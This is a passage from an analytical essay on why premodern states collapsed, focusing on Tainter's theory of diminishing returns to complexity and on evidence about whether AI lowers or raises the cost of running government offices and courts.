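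Shin and colleagues found that simple societies mostly grew in size. Past a certain level, which they call the Scale Threshold, writing, texts and money developed faster than size did. Past a later Information Threshold, societies again grew mostly in size. The Kansai region of Japan was just short of this second threshold in about AD 400 and had crossed it by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, Chinese script and a formal law code, and its dominant clan had greatly enlarged its territory. The researchers infer that a society can grow only so far before it needs better ways to keep records and make payments.

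They tentatively suggest that some societies collapsed because they never developed these. A society that had outgrown its records might govern itself badly or lose to better-organised rivals. They mention the Mississippian chiefdoms of North America, maize-farming societies that repeatedly split up and regrouped, but concede that war, bad harvests and quarrels over the succession may alone explain this instability. They also say Seshat is too small to test the idea.

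The sample contains only six regions in the Americas and omits the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan. The Maya are the most serious omission for this purpose, because their southern cities failed even though they had used a full writing system for centuries. That doesn't rule out the theory, since scribes who recorded royal victories may have been little use in organising food supplies, but any test would have to include the Maya.

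Shin and colleagues also found that the societies fell into two clusters, one simple and one complex, but this pattern turned out to be misleading. Researchers sometimes interpret such clusters as evidence that societies settle into a few stable forms. The simpler cluster, however, seems to come from how Seshat samples history. It begins following different regions at different dates and levels of complexity, which alone can make societies bunch together in the data. The apparent convergence of the most complex societies might also be an artefact, because Seshat's compilers chose their variables with premodern societies in mind, and a society that already has everything on the list can't score any higher.

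### Collapse or transformation

Many archaeologists think the word "collapse" exaggerates what happened. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, stresses how often people adapted and carried on after their states fell, and criticises Diamond's accounts in particular. The geographer Karl Butzer gives the environment a smaller role than Diamond does. In his view, a drought may set off a crisis in a society whose economy is already declining, but the outcome depends on how people respond, and they may later rebuild.

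The archaeologist Guy Middleton complained in *That Old Devil Called Collapse* (2013) that popular parables of ecological ruin misrepresent what archaeologists study. He reported in his later review, *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023* (2024), that apocalyptic stories and purely environmental explanations had become less acceptable in the field.

The Maya are a good test of these criticisms. From the late eighth century, one royal dynasty after another in the southern lowlands stopped putting up dated monuments, and the last known one dates from AD 909. Most of the great southern cities lost nearly all their people, and forest grew over the ruins. But Chichén Itzá flourished further north, one Maya kingdom stayed independent until the Spanish took it in 1697, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

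Whether this was a collapse depends on the unit being studied. The Maya as a people didn't collapse, but a single city could lose its court and most of its population within a few decades, which is fast enough to meet Tainter's definition. The southern lowlands as a whole took about 150 years, which is slow by his standard, although he treats the Maya as one of his main cases.

The critics are therefore right that the Maya did not vanish, but the southern kings, with their courts and scribes, disappeared and never came back. The Maya case is still an example of a society losing its institutional capacity, however many people survived. Sharratt (2023), who reviews research on the aftermath of collapse in the Americas, agrees that the evidence contradicts stories of apocalypse and disappearance. She warns, however, that too much emphasis on continuity hides how varied and changeable the following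 periods were.

In other cases, new evidence does change the conclusion. *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia* (2019) found that the Khmer capital declined gradually, whereas earlier accounts described a catastrophe in the fifteenth century. Angkor shouldn't be counted as a collapse if its decline was slow enough.

### Famous failures, elite sources and missing data

Books about collapse concentrate on famous failures, so they contain few surviving states for comparison. If twenty collapsed states all had expensive bureaucracies, that would be poor evidence that bureaucracy ruined them unless similar states that survived had cheaper ones.

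Databases meant to solve this problem have gaps of their own. Kemp left out 30 societies because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. They include the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), so some of the best-known collapses are missing from the survival analysis of MOROS. They also include Venice, which appears in Ciliberti's data as one of the longest-lived states. Leaving out both kinds of case might not change the survival curve much, but nobody can be sure without better dates.

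Written sources are also biased towards elites. *The people's history of collapse* observes that scholars have mostly worked from what emperors, nobles and the literate left behind, and these were the people with the most to lose. Maya inscriptions record the deeds of kings, so they end when the kings' rule ends, even if farmers nearby carried on as before. The BBC essay cites one calculation that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire had reached three-quarters of its theoretical maximum. In such an unequal empire, a landowner's lament is good evidence about landowners but not about most people. To study everyone else, archaeologists have to rely on skeletons, houses and rubbish.

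The most serious failure in this kind of research so far was a 2019 study in *Nature*, based on Seshat, which found that complex societies came before moralising gods, meaning gods who punish people for wronging one another. Its authors retracted it in 2021. As Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos recount, the anthropologist Bret Beheim and colleagues had shown that most of the relevant data were missing, and that the study had treated the gaps as evidence that a society had no such gods. When Beheim's team used only the observed data, or filled the gaps by a standard statistical method, the result reversed.

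Small early societies seldom left written records of what they believed. If researchers record a belief as absent whenever they find no evidence of it, belief will seem to appear only once a society is large and literate. Researchers studying collapse could make the same mistake. When a region stops producing inscriptions and palaces, they may record that it had no government, even though its people may have governed themselves in ways that left fewer remains.

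An error in Seshat could also affect many studies at once. Of the 127 works on this kind of history that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed, about 30 per cent engage with Seshat and about 35 per cent have Turchin as an author. Several of these works may agree because they rely on the same coding decisions. Shin and colleagues, for example, worked from Turchin's nine characteristics and accepted his initial analysis. Ciliberti's separate list of empires is therefore valuable, even though its definitions are rough.

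### Findings firm enough to use

The safest conclusion is that premodern states seldom lasted more than a few centuries. Half of the empires Ciliberti studied had ended by age 210, and Kemp's average lifespan of 326 years is of the same order. Both figures hold whether or not a state's risk of ending rises with age.

Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) draws an expiry date for states from Scheffer's work, but the curve shows only that risk levels off at around that age. If it applied to the United States, which turned 250 in 2026, the country would be in no more danger than a state three times as old. There is little reason to think it does, since the data are premodern and Wand's explanation may be the right one.

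Premodern communities often survived the end of their state, as Somali communities did after 1991. Anyone who predicts that failing institutions would now cause mass death therefore needs a further argument, for example that people in modern cities can't feed themselves if those institutions stop working.

Internal weakness plausibly makes societies collapse under shocks they would otherwise survive, but this claim is less secure. Butzer's account and the slow recoveries of the Pueblo societies both support it. Neither shows which weakness is responsible, so the rival theories about administrative costs and elite competition need their own evidence. The link between weak information processing and collapse is even more speculative. If it were real, it would count against the idea that AI makes states collapse, because AI greatly increases what a state can do with information.

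These databases contain very little about self-government. None of Seshat's nine characteristics records whether people could change what their rulers did, and MOROS records when the Roman Republic ended but not what its citizens lost. But the Republic's last century is unusually well documented, so researchers could learn more about how citizens lose control of a strong state by studying it closely than from a hazard curve for hundreds of states.

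## Rising costs of complexity as a cause of collapse

Tainter argues that rising costs weaken a society from within before it collapses. A society that keeps solving its problems by adding offices, specialists, rules and soldiers benefits less and less from each addition, until it has nothing in reserve when a drought or an invasion comes. His theory is about institutional capacity. He didn't set out to explain how people lose control of their institutions, but his main case, the Western Roman Empire, contains some evidence on that too.

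### From problems to falling returns

The first of the argument's four premises is that societies are problem-solving organisations. When harvests fail or neighbours attack, people dig canals, appoint officials or raise an army. Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argues that complexity usually grows because people need it to solve a problem, and that they then have to find the energy to support it. A common view of history is the reverse, that complexity grows because people have energy to spare.

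The second premise is that institutions need energy, and the third is that more complex societies need more of it per person. Before coal and oil, most of this energy was human labour, so every new official or soldier ate food that somebody else had to grow. People don't do this extra work for its own sake. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, cites a study of the !Kung of the Kalahari, who met their food needs by working two and a half days a week and preferred leisure to producing more.

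The fourth premise, on which the theory mainly depends, is that the marginal return on complexity eventually falls, because people first use general solutions that take few resources. Farming gives the clearest evidence. In northern Greece, labour was about 15 times more productive where farmers worked 200 hours per hectare a year than where they worked 2,000. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers raised the yearly milk yield per cow by half, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent.

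Tainter also finds diminishing returns in the production of knowledge. A 1924 Soviet study found that each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5 per cent, the third by 8 per cent and each of the next three by 4 or 5 per cent. Roman adds that drug research became about a hundred times less efficient between 1950 and 2010.

Tainter's figures for medicine are less convincing. He divides American life expectancy by the percentage of national output spent on health, and finds that this ratio fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982. But life expectancy can't double whenever health spending does, so the ratio would fall in almost any country that spent more on health, even if the spending was useful.

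Let B(C) be the total benefit that a society gets from a level of complexity C, so that the marginal return is the slope B′(C). In Tainter's account, the slope stops rising at some level C1. Between C1 and a higher level C2, more complexity still brings more benefit, but each step adds less than the one before. At C2 the slope is zero, and beyond it further complexity reduces the total benefit. Eventually, at C3, the society gets only the benefit it had at C1 but spends far more resources to get it.

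### Why a society doesn't stop in time

Falling returns aren't necessarily harmful. A sensible business keeps expanding while its returns fall, and stops when the next unit would cost more than it brings in. Tainter therefore has to explain why a society doesn't stop adding complexity at that point.

His answer is that problems keep arising. A state must respond to an invasion even if defence has become poor value, and farmers in a crowded country can't move away from trouble, as foragers often can. Much of the extra spending only keeps things as they were.

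Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's essay on Tainter's book, argues that his theory depends above all on organisations being much harder to cut back than farming methods or research, a point he makes only in scattered passages. For example, taxpayers find loopholes, the government hires people to close them, and the taxpayers look for new ones. City residents who receive free bread soon regard it as the minimum the state owes them.

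A society with falling returns on complexity becomes vulnerable because it spends its surplus on running costs and has to meet an unexpected war or famine out of current income. Its members also start to see advantages in leaving. If taxes rise while roads decay and the frontier goes undefended, a province may do better alone. Peasants, who seldom rebel successfully, can stop caring whether the state survives.

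This gives the theory an advantage over explanations that blame a single drought or invasion. As Roman points out, most societies had already survived several such shocks, so an explanation has to show why the last one was different. Tainter argues that the society had fewer resources left to respond to it. A new source of energy can put off the danger. Ancient states usually got one by conquest, and modern states got theirs from coal and oil.

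### Rome's army, taxes and silver

Conquest was very profitable for the Roman Republic. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and after Pompey conquered Syria in 63 BC it reached 340 million. Julius Caesar took so much gold from Gaul that the metal lost 36 per cent of its value.

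But Rome could loot each province only once, and then had to govern and defend it for centuries. The remaining targets were poor, like Germany, or strong, like Persia. Augustus, who largely ended the expansion, had an income of about 500 million sesterces a year and an army of 25 legions, and he often complained that he was short of money.

Later emperors responded to emergencies by putting less silver in the denarius, the coin they used to pay the troops. Nero began this in AD 64, when he faced a war with Parthia and had to rebuild Rome after the Great Fire. The following figures are from Tainter.

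| Emperor | Reign | Yearly pay of a legionary, in denarii | Average silver content of the denarius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nero | 54–68 | 225 | 92% |
| Vespasian | 69–79 | 225 | 85% |
| Domitian | 81–96 | 300 | 91% |
| Trajan | 98–117 | 300 | 85% |
| Marcus Aurelius | 161–180 | 300 | 76% |
| Septimius Severus | 193–211 | 400 | 58% |

The decline wasn't steady, since Domitian restored much of the lost silver while raising soldiers' pay. But the reign of Marcus Aurelius fits the theory closely. His predecessor, Antoninus Pius, left 675 million denarii in the treasury when he died in 161. Marcus then faced long wars against Germanic tribes and a plague that killed up to a third of the people in some areas. He spent the surplus, raised new taxes, debased the coinage and still had to auction the palace valuables. The empire survived, but it had no reserve when the next crisis came.

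Rome's third-century crisis lasted from 235 to 284 and nearly destroyed the empire. In that time Rome had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. By the 260s the coin that had largely replaced the denarius contained less than 5 per cent silver, and by the end of the century the government preferred to collect taxes in goods because its money was worth so little.

Diocletian and Constantine saved the Roman Empire by enlarging the state. The army grew from just over 300,000 soldiers before 235 to 400,000 when Diocletian took power in 284, between 500,000 and 600,000 under him and Constantine, and 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. Diocletian may also have doubled the bureaucracy. This expansion preserved what the empire already had but brought in no new land or loot, so Tainter concludes that the return on enlarging the state had fallen.

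Farmers who owned their land now owed about a third of their crops in tax, and the amount stayed the same in a bad year. Many gave up, and under the emperor Valens, who died in 378, between a third and a half of the farmland in some provinces lay abandoned. People at the time blamed taxes, and Tainter finds that none of the explanations of soil exhaustion, labour shortages and barbarian raids fits all the provinces. By the fifth century, some of the population welcomed the invaders. The last western emperor fell in 476, and the Germanic kingdoms that followed defended themselves more cheaply and, in Tainter's view, more successfully. North Africa grew richer under the Vandals and poorer again when Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

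### What the Roman evidence supports

The case supports a link between financial strain and the loss of self-government, at least in the towns. Roman cities had chosen their own magistrates, who paid for local services themselves. As the costs grew, fewer people sought office, and by Diocletian's time the offices were hereditary burdens. Later emperors seized the cities' land and income. The state also tied farm tenants to the soil and made sons follow their fathers into the army and other essential occupations. The government was short of money and labour when it took these choices away from its people, more than a century before it fell, and its army and bureaucracy were still growing.

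The evidence that complexity caused the strain is weaker. Most of the extra cost came from soldiers. Tainter estimates that the enlarged civil administration cost only as much as two or three more legions. An army of 600,000 is larger than one of 300,000, but it isn't necessarily more complex. Tainter could reply that the later army had more specialised parts, including a mobile force with expensive cavalry, but that would require separating the cost of specialisation from the cost of the extra soldiers.

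A sceptic could also say that plague and invasion ruined Rome and that high taxes were a symptom. Tainter doesn't claim to have ruled this out. He wrote that a quantitative test was impossible because no ancient society that collapsed left detailed enough records of costs and benefits. He aimed instead to see whether the theory helps make sense of the cases.

Depletion of the mines could also explain the silver figures. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) points out that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Rome's gold and silver mines in Spain. If miners had to dig deeper for less metal, the coins could have lost silver even while the government's costs were stable. The paper adds that Roman mining collapsed during the third-century crisis, but concedes that this doesn't prove the mines were exhausted.

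In one model, resources flow into an economy, part of the economy's wealth flows into a bureaucracy, and everything ends up as pollution. Each flow depends on the size of the stocks it connects. The bureaucracy raises production a little, multiplying it by 1 plus the bureaucracy's size, but drains wealth that the economy could have used to extract more resources. Since the resources don't renew themselves, production rises and then falls, often faster than it rose.

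When Bardi and colleagues plot production against the size of the bureaucracy, the curve at first resembles Tainter's, then bends back on itself. The bureaucracy shrinks, but production doesn't return to what it was when the bureaucracy was last that small, because the resources are gone. This pattern, called hysteresis, implies that a government can't restore prosperity just by cutting its staff.

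Bardi and colleagues take the resemblance between their model's curve and Tainter's as support for his theory, but this support is weak because their model produces the curve from a different cause. Production in the model falls mainly because the resource runs out, and it would also fall in their simpler version, which has no bureaucracy. They find similar curves for Roman state income plotted against army size, for the American whaling industry of 1820 to 1880 and for modern Japanese fisheries. Since the curve also fits whaling, we can't use it to tell whether administration or depletion brought down an empire.

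### A model with labourers and administrators

*A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) models only the burden of administration, without depletion. It represents a society as a network of 400 nodes, each roughly representing a family line, with random social ties between them. All start as labourers. A labourer who becomes an administrator stops producing energy but makes every labourer tied to them more productive. Labourers with such a tie are termed "coordinated", and a tie to a second administrator does not make them any more productive.

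In each time step the society produces

E = R(N_L^a + c·N_C^b)

Here N_L is the number of uncoordinated labourers, N_C is the number of coordinated ones, and c is the productivity advantage of coordination. The exponents a and b are below 1, so doubling a group of workers less than doubles its output. R is the available resource, which a random shock reduces at each step. The shocks average about 6 per cent, and large ones are rare.

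If output per head falls below a fixed need, the society appoints one more administrator, choosing the coordinated labourer with the most ties. The first administrator is the best-connected labourer. In the basic version, administrators never go back to work. The simulation ends when all 400 nodes are administrators and nobody produces anything, which represents collapse.

The standard settings are a = b = 0.75, c = 1.05, a 2 per cent chance of a tie between any two nodes, and a need of 1 unit per head. R is then about 4.47 in a step without a shock. The exact result depends on the random network, but Schunck and colleagues supply an approximation for the average case. With N_A administrators, a labourer has no tie to any of them with probability 0.98^N_A, so

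N_L ≈ (400 − N_A) × 0.98^N_A

and the remaining labourers are coordinated. With one administrator, this gives 391 uncoordinated labourers and 8 coordinated ones. Output is 4.47 × (391^0.75 + 1.05 × 8^0.75), or about 416 units, compared with 400 before. The same calculation for larger administrations gives the following results.

| Administrators | Uncoordinated labourers | Coordinated labourers | Output without a shock | Output per head |
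|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 391 | 8 | 416 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 319 | 71 | 453 | 1.13 |
| 22 | 242 | 136 | 461 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 127 | 223 | 440 | 1.10 |
| 82 | 61 | 257 | 399 | just under 1.00 |
| 200 | 4 | 196 | 258 | 0.64 |

The first administrator adds about 16 units of output, the 22nd adds almost nothing, and the marginal return turns negative at the 23rd. The society can't stay at 22 administrators, because even at this peak in output it has roughly a 12 per cent chance in each step of a shock large enough to cause a shortfall. Each shortfall adds another administrator, who makes the next shortfall more likely.

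The table also shows how a society becomes vulnerable to shocks it could once absorb. With 22 administrators, it can lose 10 per cent of its resource and still produce 415 units, which is more than it needs. With 50, the same loss reduces output to 396 units, which is too little, so it has to appoint a 51st. Once it has 82, it falls short even without a shock and adds an administrator at every step until no labourers are left.

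Most of the early gain comes from the form of the equation rather than from good administration. Even if coordination brought no advantage (c = 1), 22 administrators would raise output to about 452. The equation treats the two kinds of labourer as separate groups, each with its own diminishing returns, so two smaller groups produce more than a single large one. The rise and fall in the table is therefore partly a result of how the equation is written.

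### Two ways out of the model's collapse

Schunck and colleagues found that higher productivity makes the society last much longer. If c is 2, which is within the range they tried, a society with 50 administrators would produce about 685 units. Only a shock of more than about 42 per cent would then cause a shortfall, and a shock that large would happen roughly once in 3,000 steps. If administrators can never step down, the society still collapses eventually, but this may take longer than any simulation runs.

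The other way a society can escape collapse is if its members move between roles. In a second version of the model, every node has a small chance in each step of switching from labourer to administrator or back. The critical value of this chance is 1/N, where N is the number of nodes. For 400 nodes it is 0.25 per cent, an average of one switch per step. Shortfalls add at most one administrator per step, so above this rate an administration that includes nearly every node loses members faster than it gains them.

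This prevents collapse, but a real society in the resulting state would not count as a success. With a switching rate of 2 per cent, the simulated society survived for the whole period shown, but slightly more than half its members were administrators and it produced only about half the energy it needed. It also missed most of the prosperous early period. Schunck and colleagues call the switching social mobility and compare it to the absence of a fixed elite.

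The model illustrates Tainter's theory but does not test it. It contains no historical data, and its rules already include the theory's main premises: every problem requires more administration, administrators produce nothing, and they never leave. Schunck and colleagues say that collapse is "hardwired" into the basic version. They also mention an earlier simulation of competing premodern societies in which greater complexity made collapse less likely, but there complexity couldn't keep growing and the available food limited the size of the warrior class. The two simulations produce different results because they start from different assumptions, and only historical evidence could settle which assumptions are better.

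### Measuring complexity

Such evidence is hard to collect because researchers have not agreed on a measure of complexity. Schunck and colleagues count administrators, while Bardi's team uses the size of the army for Rome and fishing expenditure for Japan. Astral Codex Ten criticizes Tainter for applying the word loosely to anything from mining to education. Tainter could answer that a general theory needs a broad concept, and that falling returns can be measured in particular activities such as farming. But falling returns in several activities don't show that returns are falling across a whole society, especially if returns elsewhere are rising.

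Databases such as Seshat can help researchers track a society's complexity over time, but researchers would also need to know what its administration cost and what people got for it. Roman reports that Tainter doubts whether quantitative models can capture the full complexity of societies. Turchin replies that a field usually matures only once it has a mathematical theory.

### A theory that fits almost any case

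Tainter's theory can also seem too easy to confirm. If a society collapses, one can say that its returns had fallen, and if it survives, that it found a new source of energy or that the fatal shock hasn't come yet. Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026) reports that critics, including the anthropologist Edmund Leach, found the theory too simple and universal when Tainter's book came out.

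Tainter's choice of cases doesn't remove the suspicion. The investments with falling returns are conquest in Rome, intensive farming and monument building by rival Maya cities, and the addition of new communities to a trading network in Chaco Canyon, in what is now New Mexico. All three societies collapsed, and he doesn't compare them with similar societies that survived even though their institutions took as many resources to maintain.

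The theory makes some testable predictions. Returns on complexity should fall before a collapse, not only during it. People should often be better off once a failing state no longer rules them, as North Africans seem to have been under the Vandals. The risk of collapse should also rise as a state accumulates complexity, but studies of how long states last have reached different conclusions about whether the risk rises with age. If the risk is constant, Tainter's process can't be the usual reason that states end, though it might still explain why a few large ones did.

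### Who pays and who benefits

Tainter's curve adds up costs and benefits across a whole society, but in the late Roman Empire they went to different people. Rich landowners got their estates under-assessed for tax, and their neighbours had to make up the difference. By AD 400 about 20 senatorial families owned most of Gaul and Italy. For them the returns on the Roman order may have been excellent until shortly before it fell. Peasants may have abandoned their fields as much because the taxes were unfair as because they were high.

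Tainter recognizes two main views of the state, that it solves problems for everyone and that it lets an elite live off everyone else. In a passage reprinted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, he argues that on either view one has to ask what the population gets from its investment in complexity. He counts the force and ceremony that keep people obedient among the costs. His argument is reasonable up to a point, since a state does weaken when an exploited population withdraws its support. But it doesn't explain who decides to keep adding costs, or why they would stop while other people bear those costs.

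Roman and Palmer (2019), in *Growth and Decline*, give those decisions more weight. They modelled Rome's army size and coin debasement, and concluded that preventing decline would have required highly centralised control. The model by Schunck and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because its administrators use energy and produce none, so they could equally well represent an idle aristocracy. In an earlier model that Schunck and colleagues cite, society collapses because an elite consumes more than the commoners.

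### Byzantium and the option of simplifying

The eastern half of the Roman Empire faced many of the same pressures as the West but lasted until 1453. Tainter attributes its survival in the fifth century mainly to its wealth and geography. The West had perhaps a third of the East's budget and more than twice as much northern frontier to defend.

The Byzantine Empire's survival in the seventh century is a greater challenge to the theory. Plague had killed between a quarter and a third of the population from 541 onwards, and Arab armies then took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, the richest provinces. The government couldn't raise more revenue from so few people, so it cut costs. The emperor Heraclius halved army pay in 616, and around 659 the government halved it again. Soldiers received land in return for hereditary service and grew their own food. Provincial civil offices merged into the military,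 cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. The empire recovered, nearly doubled in size after 840, and became the strongest power in the region.

The Byzantine soldiers went from living off the economy to producing, roughly as the administrators do in the second version of Schunck's model. But the Byzantine government made this change on purpose and only in that direction, which may be why it worked so much better than the model's random switching.

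Tainter includes Byzantium in his theory rather than treating it as a refutation. His 2006 article lists three possible outcomes of rising complexity: collapse, as in Rome; recovery through simplification, as in Byzantium; and continued growth supported by new resources, as in modern Europe. Several European states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700 and sustained later growth with colonies and then fossil fuels. This list is more accurate than a claim that complex societies must collapse, but it predicts less, because falling returns could lead to any of the three outcomes.

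Byzantium is also hard to classify as a case of either simplification or collapse. Within a few generations it lost its richest provinces, most of its urban life and much of its learning, so it shows many of the signs of collapse on Tainter's list. But it kept a central government that could decide what to cut. Tainter calls such deliberate simplification truly rare, and thinks institutions attempt it only when they no longer have the resources to carry on as before. AI might become a cheap new source of administrative labour, which would let them postpone simplifying.

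## Whether AI lowers or raises the cost of running institutions

AI could make administration cheaper by doing part of officials' work. It could also make it more expensive, because applicants, litigants and companies can use AI to send officials far more to read. In Tainter's theory, a society's risk of collapse depends on what it gets for each addition to its institutions, so it matters which effect is larger and whether the extra work brings any benefit.

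### Time saved in government trials

In late 2024, 20,000 British officials in 12 organisations spent three months trying M365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programs such as Word and Outlook. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. Each user chose a range of minutes, and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work or compared it with the work of officials without Copilot.

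*An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), by the Department for Work and Pensions, compared survey responses from 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who didn't. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, after adjusting for differences in jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. However, this figure was based on the staff's own estimates. The licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the department had no measurements from before the trial, so the users may have been faster workers to begin with.

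*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes a smaller trial with less favourable results. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences and collected 300 diaries of the tasks users had done with Copilot. From the time saved, the evaluators subtracted time spent on output that users threw away and on tasks they had taken on only because they had Copilot. Before this adjustment, generating images appeared to save an hour and a half each time; afterwards, it added half an hour. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours. The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement.

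These three results conflict less than they seem to. In the first two trials, users reported how much time they saved, and people in the third also reported saving time on most tasks. The third trial also measured productivity but collected little data on it, so finding no rise is weak evidence that there was none.

The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, which Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*. Each of the 143 staff chose a document task or a data task, took a test without AI, and was then randomly assigned to work with or without an AI tool. On the document task, which involved answering questions about insurers' reports, staff with AI took 33 minutes and the others 50. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the AI users' answers 17 per cent higher. On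 the data task, AI users scored 12 per cent lower and finished no faster.

The tool in the Irish trial ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. AI systems had improved greatly by late 2026, so the poor result on data analysis is weak evidence of what they can do now. All four trials probably understate how much time current systems could save.

### What happens to the saved time

Saving an official half an hour a day with AI makes government cheaper only if the official does more useful work or the office needs fewer officials. At the Department for Business and Trade, some users spent the saved time on policy work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

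Earlier technology gives some reason to doubt that AI will lower the cost of running institutions. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) notes that productivity in British public services grew by only 0.2 per cent a year between 1997 and 2019, through two decades of programmes to digitise them. Its survey, conducted in March 2025, covered 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Of those who used AI, 79 per cent said it made them more productive, but only 29 per cent said their employers now expected more of them. The respondents came from an online panel and don't represent all public workers.

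The same survey suggests one reason the gains might stay small. In the EU countries, 65 per cent of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI. A worker who uses a chatbot on their own initiative can write an email faster, but can't abolish the form that made the email necessary. Offices that reorganise their work around AI could save much more. The OECD working paper *Generative AI experimentation in government* finds that few governments systematically measure the technology's performance or impact, so few would know whether they had made these savings.

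Time saved per case is a better guide to cost than time saved per day. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two small pilots that compared officials with and without an AI tool. One tool summarised asylum interviews and cut the time officials took to review a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32 per cent. The other searched government guidance on applicants' home countries and saved 37 minutes a case. Sampled decisions were about equally good with and without the tools. However, the 23 minutes don't account for the time of the specialists who had checked every interview summary beforehand and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. By November 2025 all asylum decision-makers could use the search tool, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025).

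The most impressive saving comes from Consult, a British government tool that sorts replies to public consultations by theme. It sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. That comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. But Consult also did slightly better on a standard measure of agreement, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

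Sorting replies is unusually easy to automate safely, because one misfiled reply among 50,000 hardly matters and nobody has to rule on each one. But each asylum claim or lawsuit needs its own decision, and a mistake may ruin somebody's life.

### Cheap to write, expensive to check

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions, many of them apparently written by AI, and temporarily stopped accepting any. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a study of American federal courts. Unlike the magazine, these courts have to consider every case that people file, and they can't get more judges without an act of Congress.

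For about 25 years, people without a lawyer consistently brought or defended about 11 per cent of non-prisoner federal civil cases. By the 2025 fiscal year, the share had risen to 16.8 per cent. Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, which record each motion, response, order and hearing in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 per cent more entries in their first 180 days than before capable chatbots existed, and the cases were not ending any faster.

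Shah and Levy then ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged only one in 800 complaints from before the AI period. The rise was largest in cases that mainly require a clear account of what happened, such as consumer credit disputes, and absent in patent and securities cases.

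*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that the self-represented share of cases stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent in every year from 2005 to 2022. From 2019 to 2025, self-represented cases grew by 62 per cent while cases with lawyers fell by 3 per cent. The long stability before the increase makes coincidence less likely. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because everybody got access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no group of courts without AI for comparison.

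In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million filings and found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 55 per cent more cases per quarter after the release of ChatGPT, while total filings rose by only 2.9 per cent. Courts' workload has grown mainly because self-represented cases take more of a judge's attention. Judges have to interpret clumsy arguments generously and explain procedures that a lawyer would already know.

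Before chatbots, somebody who wanted to sue in federal court had to pay a lawyer or spend days learning how to write a complaint. This discouraged many people, including some with good claims, and saved the court the work of handling their cases. AI removes most of the effort of writing a complaint. The court still has to work out whether the facts are plausible and the law applies, which takes as long as before unless the court has reliable AI of its own.

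A well-written complaint is also a less reliable sign of a strong case than it used to be. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more legal authorities than others, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of these complaints, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. Some of the authorities cited don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen employment lawsuits in which judges warned or punished self-represented plaintiffs over invented or misstated precedents. A chatbot can invent a precedent in seconds, but a judge or an opposing lawyer has to search for it to find out that it doesn't exist.

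The additional cases may be worth the courts' time. Shah and Levy found little change in the overall quality of self-represented cases, judging by how they ended. If the newcomers' claims are about as good as those of earlier litigants, AI is helping people with real grievances bring cases that were previously too difficult or expensive for them. The courts' costs rise, but so does the benefit they provide. In Tainter's terms, the return would fall only if the benefit grew by less than the cost.

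### An office with three times the cases

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year and spends four hours on each. If a full-time official works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs 25 officials. If AI halves the time per claim but also makes claims so easy to write that three times as many arrive, the office needs the equivalent of 37.5 full-time officials to decide them all.

| | Before AI | AI, same number of claims | AI, three times the claims |
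|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Hours per claim | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total hours | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Officials needed | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

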